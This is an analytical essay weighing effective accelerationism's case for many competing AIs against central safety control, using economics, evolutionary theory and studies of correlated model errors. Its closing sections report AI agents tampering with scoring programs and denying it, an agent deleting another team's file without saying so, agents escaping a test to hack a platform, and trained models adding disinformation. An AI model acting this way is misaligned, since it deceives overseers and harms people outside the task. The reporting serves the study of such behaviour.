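# Effective accelerationism's case for many competing AIs over central safety control

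## The founding texts, their authors and what they say about AI

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter and Substack in 2022. Its supporters want faster technological progress, above all in AI, and trust open competition to steer it. They oppose central safety control, in which a government, a world body or a small group of laboratories decides which AI systems people may build and use.

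The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes EA and the neighbouring field of AI safety as e/acc's chief adversaries. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival and want to develop it slowly. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that they do still want to develop it. The quarrel is therefore mostly over how fast to proceed and who decides.

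The other half of the name, "accelerationism", goes back to the philosopher Nick Land, who treated technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process, usually called techno-capital. E/acc uses this idea to argue against regulation. If a market economy is already a kind of intelligence, and a far larger one than any ministry, then a regulator who overrides it is replacing the judgment of a larger intelligence with that of a smaller one. Both of the movement's main texts start from this view of markets.

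Central safety control can mean anything from audits to a world government, and an argument against world government may not rule out audits. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and also called for auditing and certification. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind e/acc's best-known Twitter account, described a much more sweeping form of control to Hsu in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast Manifold. He feared a world government that would absorb the leading laboratories and persuade everyone else that they are not responsible enough to have AI.

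### How the texts came about

In May 2022 Verdon, using the Twitter name Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism" and invited readers to join. The New Atlantis reports that he later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". He had opened the account while working on secret projects at Google X, the company's experimental arm, where he felt watched and thought that restrictions on his speech were starting to limit his thinking. He chose the name as cover, hoping people would guess that he worked at Amazon. He also wanted strangers to judge his ideas without first looking up his rank.

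The writing grew out of Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms where Verdon met another pseudonymous poster, bayeslord. After one long session the group wrote up some notes, which became the first e/acc blog post. Verdon and bayeslord later referred readers to it as "the original post by Swarthy", a third pseudonym. The text that spread was their next one, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which went up on Substack on 10 July 2022. Verdon recalls writing the Notes in his last two weeks of holiday before he started his company, Extropic. The opening lines describe them as "quickly put together point-form notes", which is fair. The movement's founding document is a list of bullet points, and a premise-by-premise analysis of its claims, which they deserve, should take that into account.

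Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave these ideas a much larger audience when he posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. In place of endnotes, the Manifesto has a list of "patron saints" to read, headed by @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. Their inclusion matters more than their position, because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts first. The list also includes Land and the economist Friedrich Hayek. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen was formalizing a position that tech executives and posters like Beff Jezos already held.

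Few readers of the Manifesto knew who Beff Jezos was until 1 December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Verdon in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). The next day Verdon posted a photograph under his own name. Fortune (2023) described Verdon's company, Extropic, that month as a "stealth" AI hardware startup. Verdon and Andreessen both stand to gain from what they argue for. Extropic is developing chips that would run AI on far less energy, and Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones.

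### What the Notes and the Manifesto claim

Verdon and bayeslord begin with a claim about physics, that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up. They see life, intelligence, companies and states as products of that tendency. They therefore consider capitalism a form of intelligence that moves resources towards whatever is useful to civilization. They use a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher to conclude that markets with high variance find and exploit opportunities better than "top-down optimal control". Variance here means the spread of differences in a population, a term they extend from organisms to firms, ideas and policies.

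Their objections to top-down control are more specific than their physics. They argue that regulators use crude models to predict the effects of an intervention, see only part of the society they regulate, and receive reports that lose accuracy on the way up. Even total surveillance would not solve this, because regulators would still have to reduce a chaotic system to terms a human can follow. A hierarchy also has no defense against the corruption of its "root nodes", the few positions at the top on which everything below depends.

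That complaint about root nodes is the closest the Notes come to arguing against concentrated AI, but it is about institutions, and the authors do not extend it to AI systems. Their closing suggestion, an "archipelago" of small network states that compete for members and capital, is also about governments.

They wrote little about AI itself in the Notes. The abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, appears twice, both times in a label for opponents. They hold that over-regulation suppresses variance and so slows progress, and they reassure worried readers that conscious forms of intelligence will outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. They also profess no particular allegiance to biological life. None of this gives human readers a reason to feel safe, since a future in which machines had replaced people could count as a success on these terms. The Notes contain nothing on how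 many AI systems there should be, who should own them, or what happens if the market produces a single winner.

Andreessen keeps the conclusion but drops most of the physics. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", and borrows Hayek's idea that no planner can gather what scattered buyers and sellers know. He adds market discipline, the pressure on sellers to improve or leave the market because buyers can go elsewhere. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and argues that slowing it down causes deaths that it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

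Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, whose names include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He lists these ideas without answering them, and the Manifesto does not consider the possibility that an AI system might do serious harm that its makers did not intend. It does not discuss open-source AI either.

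The Manifesto contains the sentence "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." Although it is not about AI, it has more bearing on rival AIs than any other sentence in the text. If it held without exception, open competition could never leave one AI dominant. Andreessen gives no argument for it. He also names monopolies and cartels among his enemies, so he evidently thinks they do arise, presumably with help from governments.

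The two texts differ on the place of humans. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine is "not anti-human" and that it "works for us". In the Notes, Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move to non-biological forms as it spreads to the stars. A follower of e/acc who calls open competition "safe" may therefore not mean safe for humans. Andreessen presents his creed as a material philosophy and denies that it is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. His claim that it is political is hard to dispute, because who may build AI is a question about power.

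### From many companies to many AIs

Neither the Notes nor the Manifesto explicitly argues that many AIs are safer than one. Andreessen came closer four months before the Manifesto, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that large AI companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but should not achieve regulatory capture, in which firms bend the rules that govern them in their own favor, or form a government-protected cartel. He also wanted startups to build just as aggressively and open-source AI to spread without barriers, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* Under this plan, there would be many developers and many AI systems.

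Andreessen, however, defends competition between companies, and safety is not his reason for wanting it. He holds that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023) and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill anyone. If so, there is no dangerous AI for other AIs to restrain. His firm, introducing the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), described him as explaining why the free market should decide AI's future.

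Andreessen's position on China directly contradicts the idea of a balance. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not, and his remedy is for the West to achieve it first. Someone who believed that rival AIs keep one another in check would settle for parity. Andreessen does fear that a few protected firms will control the technology for everyone, a fear that also appears in the later argument.

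In the Manifold interview, Verdon told Hsu that "the greatest danger is actually a huge gap in capabilities", whether the stronger party is a company or a country, and that spreading AI power widely would lead to a good future. He argued that if governments merge with their leading laboratories, each country will end up with a "singleton AI", and competition between them could lead to large wars. If there are many AI systems of more equal power, he said, nobody has an incentive to fight on that scale, and "many lives are saved".

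Strictly, a singleton is a single AI, or a single holder of AI, with no rival able to check it. Verdon uses the word more loosely when he describes several national singletons facing one another, since each would have rivals. He also accuses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of being "obsessed" with building a singleton, but cites no document or statement from the company. His main remedy is open source, which he calls a great mechanism but "not perfect". In AI, "open source" usually refers to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run.

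| Text | Date | Claim about decentralization | Are many AIs safer than one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Notes | 10 July 2022 | Markets with high variance adapt better than control from the top | No such claim |
| *Why AI Will Save the World* | 6 June 2023 | Large firms, startups and open-source developers should all build AI, with no protected cartel | Only in part: Andreessen opposes a cartel but wants Western dominance |
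| The Manifesto | 16 October 2023 | Markets beat planning because knowledge is scattered | No such claim |
| The Manifold interview | July 2026 | AI power should spread so widely that nobody can dominate | Yes, outright |

### Reading Beff Jezos

Verdon has posted thousands of tweets that could fill the gap between 2022 and 2026, but his own account of his Beff Jezos persona is a reason to be careful with them. He says Twitter's algorithm rewarded violent agreement and violent disagreement alike, so opinion on any subject drifted towards two extremes. On AI, he says, the Bay Area had only one extreme, the safety camp. His real views might lie somewhere between safety and "unfettered acceleration", but he used Jezos as an "instrumental character" to argue for the opposite extreme. He wanted to shift the middle of the debate, and policy with it. Nuanced posts took him a long time and found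 few readers, while he could send out a hundred blunt ones in a day.

So a post from the account is decent evidence of which way Verdon wanted to move the debate, but poor evidence of the policy he thinks best. The longer texts deserve more weight. In the interview he says that he once favoured pure decentralization and now thinks some balance with central authority is important. He also says that AI may need some regulation, though nothing that anyone is currently proposing.

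This explanation is convenient because it lets an author disown whatever has aged badly, and Hsu, a sympathetic host, did not press him on it. But the milder position predates 2026. The New Atlantis had earlier reported that both founders repeatedly said they supported work to align AI with human welfare, and it quoted bayeslord calling reliability engineering "valuable work". It is unclear whether the loud version helped their cause. The musician Grimes warned them in a Twitter discussion that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to agitate for regulation, but Verdon says that "we won", at least for now.

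The case for many competing AIs rests on three arguments, about variation, knowledge and the balance of power. The Notes argue that a varied population of firms and systems adapts faster than a uniform one. They also argue that no central body can know enough to choose well for everyone, a point Andreessen puts most plainly. The third argument, which Verdon makes in the interview, is the only one that is about AI systems from the start. He argues that if their strengths are roughly equal, none can dominate the rest.

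## The argument from variation and natural selection

Verdon and bayeslord build this argument from the bottom up, starting with physics and ending with regulation. In order, with a few gaps filled in, it runs:

1. The laws of thermodynamics favor arrangements of matter that capture free energy (energy that can do work) and use it up.
2. Natural selection is a special case of this tendency, and competition between firms works in the same way.
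3. Selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness, which means how fast each type reproduces or spreads.
4. Central control suppresses those differences, because a uniform society is easier to control.
5. A centrally controlled system therefore loses to an adaptive one in the long run.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* limits its conclusion to "sufficiently long timescales". A controlled system could therefore do better for a while, which is a problem for the argument if the worry is about early, irreversible harm.

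### What the physics supports

The physics comes from Jeremy England, whose work Verdon and bayeslord cite. England studies driven systems, in which an outside source such as sunlight keeps supplying energy. England and co-authors argue in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) that such systems tend towards states that reliably absorb and dissipate energy from their particular source. Particles stuck in one arrangement need a burst of energy to move to another, and they get it more often if their arrangement absorbs energy well. If they then shed that energy as heat, they no longer have enough to go back. After many of these nearly one-way moves, the matter ends up in shapes that look fitted to their surroundings. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

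The underlying formula compares a path with the same path run backwards:

P(path) / P(reverse path) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat released along the path, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse.

The claim in the Notes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy presumably comes from this formula, but the formula does not show which futures are more likely. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains that a path can be more likely than its own reversal without being more likely than a different path from the same starting point. A dropped glass is far more likely to shatter than its pieces are to reassemble, but that is no reason to expect glasses to fall. The paper also describes the link from the formula to adaptation as "still somewhat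 controversial".

The step from physics to evolution is also looser than it looks in the Notes. England and co-authors stress that their argument makes no reference to self-replication or natural selection. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) does connect the two for systems that can copy themselves, since versions that take in energy better will leave successors that do the same. The further step to corporations and governments is Verdon and bayeslord's own. Even if every step held, the argument would not show how many AIs there should be, because one enormous data center turns electricity into heat just as well as a thousand small ones.

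Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, thinks the physics is there to impress. She picks out the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which the Notes mention without explaining, and suspects it is meant to appeal to technologists who trust whatever sounds scientific, "even if it's nonsense". She questions the motive but doesn't examine the mathematics. England's theory is a serious attempt to explain how matter behaves under a steady supply of energy, not nonsense, but it can't support a conclusion about regulation. The biological argument doesn't need the physics, because firms and products do compete, and some do spread at the expense of others, whatever the underlying reason.

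### Fisher's theorem

Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In modern form:

change in mean fitness per generation = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

"Additive" variance is the part of the differences that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes, and offspring inherit this part reliably.

Suppose a population is split evenly between two types that breed true, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the mean rises by 0.01 / 1.1, or about 0.009, in the first generation and by less in each later one.

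| Generation | Share of the fitter type | Mean fitness | Gain in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.172 | 0.0041 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.195 | 0.0008 |
| 26 | 99.1% | 1.198 | 0.0003 |

Verdon and bayeslord are right that a population has to maintain variance to stay adaptable, but competition alone doesn't maintain it, because selection uses it up. Something else has to keep supplying new types, as mutation does in biology. In AI, the supply would come from new laboratories and new research, and leaving the market alone guarantees neither if the leading firm can buy or outspend every newcomer.

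The theorem also describes how fast fitness rises, not how high it is. A population of only the 1.2 type has no variance and never improves, yet it is fitter than the mixed population in every row of the table. A regulator who knew in advance which type was fitter could skip the 26 generations. The argument therefore works only if regulators cannot know this, which is the claim of the separate argument about knowledge and markets.

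Fisher's theorem has other limits when applied to AI. Only variance in fitness counts, so selection would have no effect on a hundred chatbots that had different personalities but grew at the same rate. The theorem also covers only the change caused by selection, so mean fitness can still fall if the environment worsens at the same time. And firms are a poor analogy for genes, since they copy one another's products and change their own on purpose.

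The claim that central control suppresses variance is plausible for a moratorium, or for a license that only a few laboratories can get. It is much weaker for audits, which can leave every design that passes on the market. Some central controls even add variance, as when an antitrust authority stops a dominant firm from buying its rivals and so keeps more types of AI in the population than there would otherwise be.

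### Would one better replicator take everything?

In July 2026 Verdon applied the argument to AI in an exchange on X, writing that physics makes a singleton "far from optimal". The pseudonymous poster roon, who works at OpenAI, replied that one better replicator could take almost everything. Verdon answered that changing environments favor hedged bets.

The simple model behind Fisher's theorem supports roon's claim. If a newcomer with fitness 1.2 starts as 1% of a population and the rest have fitness 1.0, it makes up more than 99% after 51 generations, or after 14 if its fitness is 2.0. Nothing in the model prevents a complete takeover. An AI that improved itself faster than its rivals could also widen its advantage over time.

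Verdon replies by letting the environment in the model vary, and he can draw on a real result here. Suppose one type doubles in wet years and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in dry years, while another does the opposite, and wet and dry years are equally common. Over one wet year and one dry year, either type multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so after ten years about a third of it remains. A lineage that produces both types and re-mixes them evenly every year grows by a factor of (2 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2 each year, whatever the weather, and after ten years it is about six times its original size. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging.

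But the benefit comes from re-mixing the two types, and having both around is not enough. If they compete side by side and each keeps whatever it wins, both still shrink to a third. Someone or something has to move resources from each year's winner back to that year's loser. An investor does this by rebalancing a portfolio, but a market in which the leading laboratory spends its revenue on a larger data center does the reverse.

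A more serious problem for Verdon is that a bet-hedging lineage is a single lineage. A singleton that ran several strategies and rebalanced them would also grow by 1.2 a year. His answer therefore works against a singleton that bets everything on one approach, but not against a diversified one.

Hedging also protects only the lineage as a whole. Every year, half of the lineage loses 60% of its numbers, and the calculation doesn't include bystanders. If the losing type this year is an AI that runs hospitals badly, patients are harmed even though the lineage grows by 20%.

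### How much rival AIs differ

Having many AIs is a hedge only if they differ from one another. Ecologists use the term "response diversity" for variation in how the parts of a system that do the same job react to a shock. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applies this concept to AI. A spare model adds protection only if it doesn't fail when the others do. Dozens of companies now sell language models, and no central body chooses their designs, so there is variation among models to measure.

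*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which weakens the case that competition among the leading models will produce variety.

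They also simulated a job market, using 20 models to score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, under 1% of applicants would get no interview anywhere, but about 20% got none when firms used randomly assigned models. Some of those applicants were surely poor candidates, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

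In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, because multiple-choice tests leave little room for originality. They collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of more than 70 models and reported on 25 models in detail. To measure similarity, they turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning. Responses from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses to different prompts. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

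Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that that comparison makes the finding look stronger than it is, because any two answers to the same question will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained. In Schaeffer and Miranda's own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a matched set of human answers, so this evidence doesn't settle whether models are more alike than people.

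The multiple-choice results have met a similar objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the 2025 study. Two students who both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will agree a lot without copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard each question was, the excess agreement on Helm shrank sharply and in places turned slightly negative. But their method can miss real similarity when all the models are alike. When they ran it on OpenAI's models alone, it found almost no correlation because it treated the models' shared failings as hard questions. On HuggingFace, where the models are more varied, they concluded that some real similarity remains and is related to who built the model.

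Why models fail together may not matter much for safety. If a problem is so hard that every model gets it wrong, no rival is there to catch the mistake. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models fail together predicted about 2%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

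Combining forecasts from different models is still better than combining forecasts from copies of one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and at 0.40 between different models. If N forecasters' errors correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies therefore count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models count as 2.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, found a higher correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 answers count as 1.65.

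An e/acc supporter can reasonably reply that evolution keeps what works rather than taking averages. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. A process that could identify which model had succeeded would therefore benefit from the variation. Tieman and Markou also found useful variation. They compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. The least similar pairs shared about half as much error beyond chance as the most similar pairs did.

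Selection can make use of variation among AIs where people can check the results and survive the failures, as is mostly true in software and mathematics. It doesn't help with a mistake that no model flags and that people can't recover from, because they get no later chance to choose the model that would have got it right.

### From "favored" to "good"

Even if open competition does produce fitter AI systems than any regulator could, those systems may not be better for people, because fitness only measures how fast something spreads. A tumor is fitter than the tissue around it while the patient lives, and a chatbot that flatters its users may spread faster than one that corrects them.

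A reader made the same objection in a comment under the Notes, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe". The doctor spends the visit telling her how the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. The doctor is right about the biology, but it isn't a reason to let her die.

The Notes close the gap by changing a word. Verdon and bayeslord first write that the universe favors matter that captures free energy and converts it to *entropy*. When they later state the movement's aim, civilizations are converting free energy to *utility*. Entropy is a physical quantity and utility is something that somebody wants, and they don't explain how one became the other. They might answer that resisting selection is futile, so its direction is the only sensible goal, but they also urge readers to help it accelerate, which would be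 pointless if human choices made no difference. They also profess no particular allegiance to biological life, so whoever enjoys the utility need not be human.

Andreessen has a better answer. The Manifesto says that techno-capital "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas", and that it may be "the most pro-human thing there is". In his version, customers select products by choosing to pay for them, which ties fitness to something people want. That tie is already loose, because buyers have little reason to consider harm to third parties. It also depends on people remaining the customers. As AI agents take over more of the buying, from one another as well as from firms, products could keep competing and improving by a standard that no person set. Andreessen's only protection against that is his stated belief that "All the machines work for us."

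## The argument that markets know more than central regulators

E/acc holds that no regulator can tell in advance which AI systems will turn out best. Verdon and bayeslord give engineering reasons for this in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, and Andreessen gives economic ones in the Manifesto. The economic argument is stronger and leaves more room for safety rules.

### A regulator's view of a chaotic system

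Verdon and bayeslord compare a regulator to a controller that measures a machine, predicts what it will do and adjusts it. They argue that regulation goes wrong because the regulator has a partial view, unreliable reports and crude models, which they call "low-order". A first-order model assumes that doubling a fee doubles its effect, and a second-order model lets that straight-line relationship bend once. Neither would predict that a license fee could have no effect at first and then suddenly drive half the startups abroad.

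They add that society is chaotic, which means that small errors of measurement grow exponentially:

error(t) = error(0) × exp(λt)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every month, measuring society ten times as precisely keeps a forecast useful for only 3.3 months longer. On that assumption, even much better data would not let a planner forecast far ahead. But Verdon and bayeslord don't show that economies behave this way or estimate how fast the errors would grow.

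The larger problem is that a controller can often keep a system within limits without predicting it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. The Notes argue against "optimal control", or steering the whole of society towards the best outcome. Keeping models that fail a bioweapons test off the market is much easier. Firms also see only part of the system, and their models of it are often just as crude. They cope by trying things and correcting their mistakes, which regulators can also do, though usually more slowly.

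Verdon has since turned the complaint about hierarchies into a rule about how much control the center should have. In the 2026 Manifold interview, he argued that only a few bits of information about society reach the top, so only a few bits of control should come back down. This rule still allows some central control, which fits his recent acceptance of some central authority.

A result in control theory shows that, compared with the best fixed action, feedback can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty from a system for each bit the controller measures. A regulator who knows little therefore can't fine-tune. But a fixed action, such as a flat ban on training large models, needs no measurement. The ban takes only one bit to communicate, and few policies are more restrictive. An audit scheme that lets nearly every model through may take hundreds of pages to describe. Counting bits therefore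 favors blunt rules over detailed ones, and Verdon presumably doesn't want that outcome.

### Hayek and the price of tin

Andreessen takes his version of the argument from Hayek (1945), who asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* how a society can make good use of knowledge that no single mind possesses. Much of this knowledge is local rather than scientific. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statisticians lose them when they group together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

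Those people still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek used tin to explain how they find out. If somebody discovers a profitable new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, the price of tin rises. A manufacturer doesn't need to know which happened, because the higher price is reason enough to use less tin or switch to a substitute. The switch makes the substitute scarcer, so its users economize too, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for the substitute. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without being ordered to, though perhaps only a handful know why.

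The same reasoning applies to the chips that run AI. When chips become scarce, a hospital and a game studio that rent them will each give up the uses they value least, and no ministry has to weigh a radiology tool against a video game. Hayek's argument is very hard to answer as an objection to a government allocating computing power by plan.

Andreessen goes further than Hayek. He writes that "all actual information is on the edges" and that the center "knows nothing". Hayek accepted that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command the best scientific knowledge available. But he added that somebody has to choose the experts, and that scientific knowledge is only a small part of the knowledge an economy needs.

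The argument therefore depends largely on which kind of knowledge a safety decision requires. A law office will know better than any agency whether a chatbot suits it, because that is local knowledge. Whether a model can help someone design a pathogen is much closer to scientific knowledge, because the answer is the same for every buyer and finding it requires difficult tests that most buyers could not run.

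### Harm that prices leave out

In the tin example, everyone who has to adjust buys or sells something. But if the smelter poisons a river, the families downstream have no part in the sale, and the price of tin won't include the damage unless someone makes the smelter pay for it. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. Similarly, when someone buys an AI system that writes convincing scams, the victims have no part in the sale.

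Hayek accepted rules for cases like this. *The Road to Serfdom*, published a year before the tin essay, held that a state can ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition. His test was whether the gains outweighed the social costs. He opposed an authority that directs production. A rule that every developer of powerful models must test them for help with pathogens resembles the precautions he allowed for poisons. He would have been more troubled by licenses that an official grants case by case, because he wanted the state to bind itself by general rules announced in advance.

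Andreessen himself relies on effects that sellers ignore. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, with the other 98% going to society. He takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropic. But if most of the benefit can go to people other than the seller, so can most of the harm, and the seller has little reason to consider either.

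Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader version of this objection a month after the Manifesto. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay is very harmful, but disagreed that speed is all that matters. He argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that others do. In his view, maximizing profit will not automatically lead to these technologies, so people have to choose the direction deliberately.

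This is a fair criticism of the Manifesto, but it doesn't show that a government would choose better. Buterin's readers seem wary of letting anyone choose. In polls on three platforms, he asked whether they would rather let one party monopolize a technology too dangerous for general use or have everyone wait ten years for it. They voted overwhelmingly for the delay, whichever of three monopolists he proposed. His followers aren't a random sample, but the result suggests that distrust of central power can lead people to support slowing down as well as speeding up. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, Verdon and Buterin later debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

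### Does market discipline make AI behave better?

Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. Self-interest gives the butcher a reason to sell good meat because his customers eat it and can go elsewhere if it is bad. That incentive is weaker when customers can't judge what they are buying.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a small experiment on how competition affects language models. Two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama to imitate the winning versions and, in a variant called text feedback, also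 to predict the audience's comments. They then tested both models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task, and used the larger GPT-4o to flag false or harmful content.

These are the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% is a tie.

| Task and model | Win rate | Flagged problem | Before training | After training |
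|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. They told the models to stay truthful, but problems still became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often and spread less disinformation. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

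El and Zou report the changes in their abstract as relative increases, which makes them sound larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. For sales and elections, they also pair the gain from one training run with the harm from another. They compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so some of the change may come from retraining itself rather than competition.

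An e/acc supporter could raise a stronger objection, which is that the simulated shoppers choose once, from the pitch alone. They never receive the product, discover that the case isn't silicone and switch to another seller, so the experiment leaves out the market discipline that Andreessen relies on. El and Zou also tested the Llama sales model on people, who preferred its descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but those people never received a product either. The results apply best where the audience learns the truth late or never, as with a false claim about a candidate or a distant bombing.

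On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which provides evidence from models on the market. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating rates varied widely across 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

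So competition had not pushed every developer towards a common standard of honesty by December 2026, though it still might. InternetUA points out that most public safety data had come from developers' own tests, and buyers can't penalise developers for faults they don't know about. Asking the model doesn't help much. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A public ranking now lets customers compare models. E/acc supporters can fairly point out that a private company produced the ranking, but the British institute is a central body, and it had found out something that buyers didn't know. If market discipline works on cheating, the worst models should now improve or lose customers.

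Even a well-informed buyer, however, would miss one of Gray Swan's cases. An agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The person who asked for the space got it, and might happily use the agent again.

The ranking also fits poorly with the view that more developers will mean better behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But a low cheating score doesn't guarantee safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

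### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Even where a safety rule is justified in principle, the largest firms may shape it to suit themselves. A rule that looks fair can still favor them, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $10 million spends half.

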